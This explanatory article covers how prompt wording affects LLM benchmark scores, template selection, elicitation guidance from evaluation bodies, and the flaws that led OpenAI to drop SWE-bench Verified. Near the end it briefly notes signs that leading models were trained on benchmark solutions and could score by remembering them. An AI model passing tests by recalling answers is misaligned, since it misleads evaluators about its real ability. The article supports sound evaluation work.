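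Maia Polo and colleagues checked the estimates against complete results for up to 259 templates per task. On MMLU, they could estimate the distribution of accuracy over 100 templates with about as much compute as running two templates in full. Estimating the median took the fewest runs, and estimating the extremes, including worst-case accuracy, took the most.

The simple version of PromptEval assumes that a better template is better for every item. Sadrieh's thesis contradicts this, because it found that the interaction between template and item was the largest source of variability. The checks show that PromptEval can still estimate averages well, but its predictions for individual items deserve less trust.

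The full MMLU results also show that averaging across subjects can hide prompt sensitivity. For each of 15 open models, accuracy over all 57 subjects varied fairly little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under all of them. Within a single subject, most models had an average spread of around 10 points. Measuring accuracy on the law questions alone therefore requires more templates than measuring the overall score.

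Finding the best template is harder than estimating the average score across templates. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes with the evaluation conditions, especially when the evaluation budget is small. The paper recommends choosing by a lower confidence bound, which penalises uncertain scores. Suppose one template scores 84% on 50 items and another scores 82% on 400. Subtracting two standard errors gives lower bounds of about 74% and 78%, so the method picks the second template.

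Reporting the best template's score also favors evaluators who try more templates. If accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten templates will score about 7.7 points above the average one. The best score can be a legitimate estimate of how well a model performs when the task is clear, but a comparison between models is fair only if each gets the same number of attempts, and the evaluator should confirm the winning score on fresh items. Messing cites a study that found 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch, of which only the top scorer was published. Messing projects that picking the best of 27 would add 41 points to a model's rating on the site's Elo scale with one LLM judge and a single prompt, but only 7 points with scores averaged over five prompts and three judges.

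### Is a stable score a sign of a good prompt?

Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that if rewording a prompt barely changes a model's answers, the prompt probably leaves little unspecified. Conversely, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, treats unstable scores as a possible sign of ambiguity. Its example guidelines recommend checking whether a task has several plausible interpretations if an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs. Other possible causes include crashes and lucky guesses. Unstable answers alone don't show that the prompt is underspecified, since small models also changed their answers to fully specified medical questions.

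Stable answers can still be wrong, as when a model gives every item the same label. A less obvious failure occurs when all the templates omit the same information. Suppose ten templates ask a model to rate film reviews from 1 to 5, but none specifies which end of the scale is good. The model treats 5 as the best rating every time, while the answer key uses 1. The ten accuracy scores will be close together and very low, because none of the rewordings supplies the missing information.

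A few items with obvious answers would expose this error, because the model would give the warmest review a 5 and the harshest a 1. When METR sorts failures, it treats a mistake like this one as more likely to come from an easily fixed habit or assumption than from a lack of ability if the model keeps making it in the same direction and an attentive non-expert could spot and correct it.

### What would a competent person need to be told?

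A prompt can also contain too much information. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that anyone can get a model to score 100% by putting the correct answer in the prompt, which doesn't show how the model would do on new questions. Few evaluators would do that, but a detailed prompt can include part of a solution less obviously, as some of the code prompts in Zi and colleagues' study did.

A prompt should be written for someone who has the relevant skill but doesn't know what the evaluator has in mind. It should include whatever that person would need to recognise a correct answer, and leave out advice on how to find one. A programmer asked for running totals needs to know whether the first total includes the first number, but not how to split up the calculation. An economist grading levels of strategic reasoning needs the codebook's definitions of those levels.

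The question must also state what the scoring rules require. In an example from Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, the grader requires at least two of five possible points, so the question must ask for two. Otherwise, a knowledgeable person might reasonably stop after one.

METR draws a similar line for agents. It counts a failure as spurious if the model didn't know today's date or how its tools work, because adding the same few sentences to every prompt would fix it. It counts a failure as real if the model lacked a hint that would help only with that task. Requiring identical text for every test item keeps the prompt from revealing any single answer, but this isn't sufficient, because the text could still include a general method for solving the test's puzzles.

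The evaluator can also test the prompt on several people who haven't seen the answer key. At AISI, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically revised the questions and grading guidance two or three times, each time after having people or models answer the questions. The people must see exactly what the model sees. METR warns of tasks on which people did better because they used information that the agent couldn't access.

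People can do poorly even when a question is clear. When AISI paid participants a base rate per answer plus a bonus for correct ones, some gave a brief wrong answer to anything that looked hard and moved on. A prompt that passes the human test may still be unclear to a model. Some base models apparently need a cue that people don't, such as the word "Answer:", to respond to a multiple-choice question with an answer.

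### Do people's answers change with the instructions?

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave human annotators and five open models the same reworded instructions. The annotators did two subjective tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Each task had a base instruction and nine variants. Some variants only reversed the order of the labels or added typos, while others changed the labels, added definitions or asked for a confidence score. Ten people labelled each text under each instruction, and each person saw only one version of a task. Each model answered 100 times.

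They compared the answers under a variant, *P*, with those under the base instruction, *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With *M* as the average of the two distributions,

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

which is zero if the distributions are identical. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, so people seem to be the more sensitive group.

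Small samples inflate the measure, as Li and colleagues recognise, so that reading would be wrong. Two sets of ten answers drawn from the same five-label distribution differ by about 0.1 on average through chance alone (with natural logarithms), compared with about 0.01 for sets of 100. The variation across variants is more revealing. The human figure hardly depended on the variant, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the models' figure had a standard deviation of 0.14, as models reacted strongly to some changes and weakly to others.

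Some prompt variants also had statistically significant effects on people's answers. Five of the nine variants shifted the offensiveness ratings, including reversing the label order, adding definitions and asking for a confidence score. Three of the nine shifted the emotion labels, including misspelling the labels and asking people to be careful. Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than models, but these results show that both do affect people.

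The human results give evaluators a baseline. If replacing five verbal labels with a seven-point scale changes people's answers, a model whose answers also change isn't necessarily defective. But nobody saw two versions of the same task, so the study shows that groups answer differently under different instructions, not how often an individual would switch. It also used subjective tasks, on which people disagree anyway, and Li and colleagues recommend repeating it with objective ones. LLaMA-3.3-70B, the largest of the models, was the least sensitive.

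### How hard should evaluators try?

Official guidance now treats a badly chosen prompt as a source of error in measuring capability. NAAIMES, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* for independent evaluators in July 2026. The guidance says that a prompt that works badly with a model shows little about what the model could do if prompted well. It recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way, but allows the prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. It also asks evaluators to record every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

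This effort is usually called elicitation, which also includes giving a model tools, solved examples or several attempts. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that the best techniques differ between models, so they optimise the techniques separately for each model. To avoid fitting the prompts to the test, they take solved examples from one set of questions, choose techniques using a second and measure the final score on a third.

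METR's guidelines go furthest in correcting for unclear tasks. Evaluators first improve the agent on a set of practice tasks, then run the test tasks and read every run that fell short of the best score. If the instructions were ambiguous and the agent acted on a reasonable interpretation that scored badly, METR classes this as a bug in the task. The evaluator can fix the problem and repeat the run, or count the run as a success. METR treats simple formatting errors the same way. Reasoning failures still count as failures if the evaluator couldn't fix them on the practice tasks.

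These corrections mostly raise scores, which makes sense when the danger is underestimating a model. They would misrepresent everyday performance, because ordinary users don't repair failed runs. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses, and they date from March 2024, when agents were much weaker.

In the EU, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits developers that sign it to eliciting their models' capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), they must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. The methods must match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. A developer could need two sets of prompts to meet both conditions, since a determined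 attacker will refine a prompt for far longer than a typical customer will. Developers can comply with the EU's AI Act without following the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

### SWE-bench Verified

Many of the tasks in SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, turned out to be unclear. The benchmark gives a model a real bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project and runs hidden tests on the code the model writes. People wrote those reports for maintainers who knew the project, so many leave out details an outsider would need.

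In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators then released 500 problems that had passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new set, so its low original score was partly due to flaws in the problems. The two scores aren't directly comparable, however, because the review removed unclear problems instead of rewriting them, and the remaining ones may also be easier.

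SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding ability, but the review of its problems had missed many faults. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention, and others checked for unmentioned features. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions.

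The 59.4% comes from problems that models found hard, so it doesn't apply to the whole set, but it amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%. A programmer working only from the descriptions could fail most of these through no fault of their own, so a fair score would be not much more than 84%. A model that scored well above that would have had to guess the unstated requirements or remember them from training. Small differences between models near that level are therefore weak evidence of which one programs better, and Messing notes that SWE-bench scores come without a margin of error.
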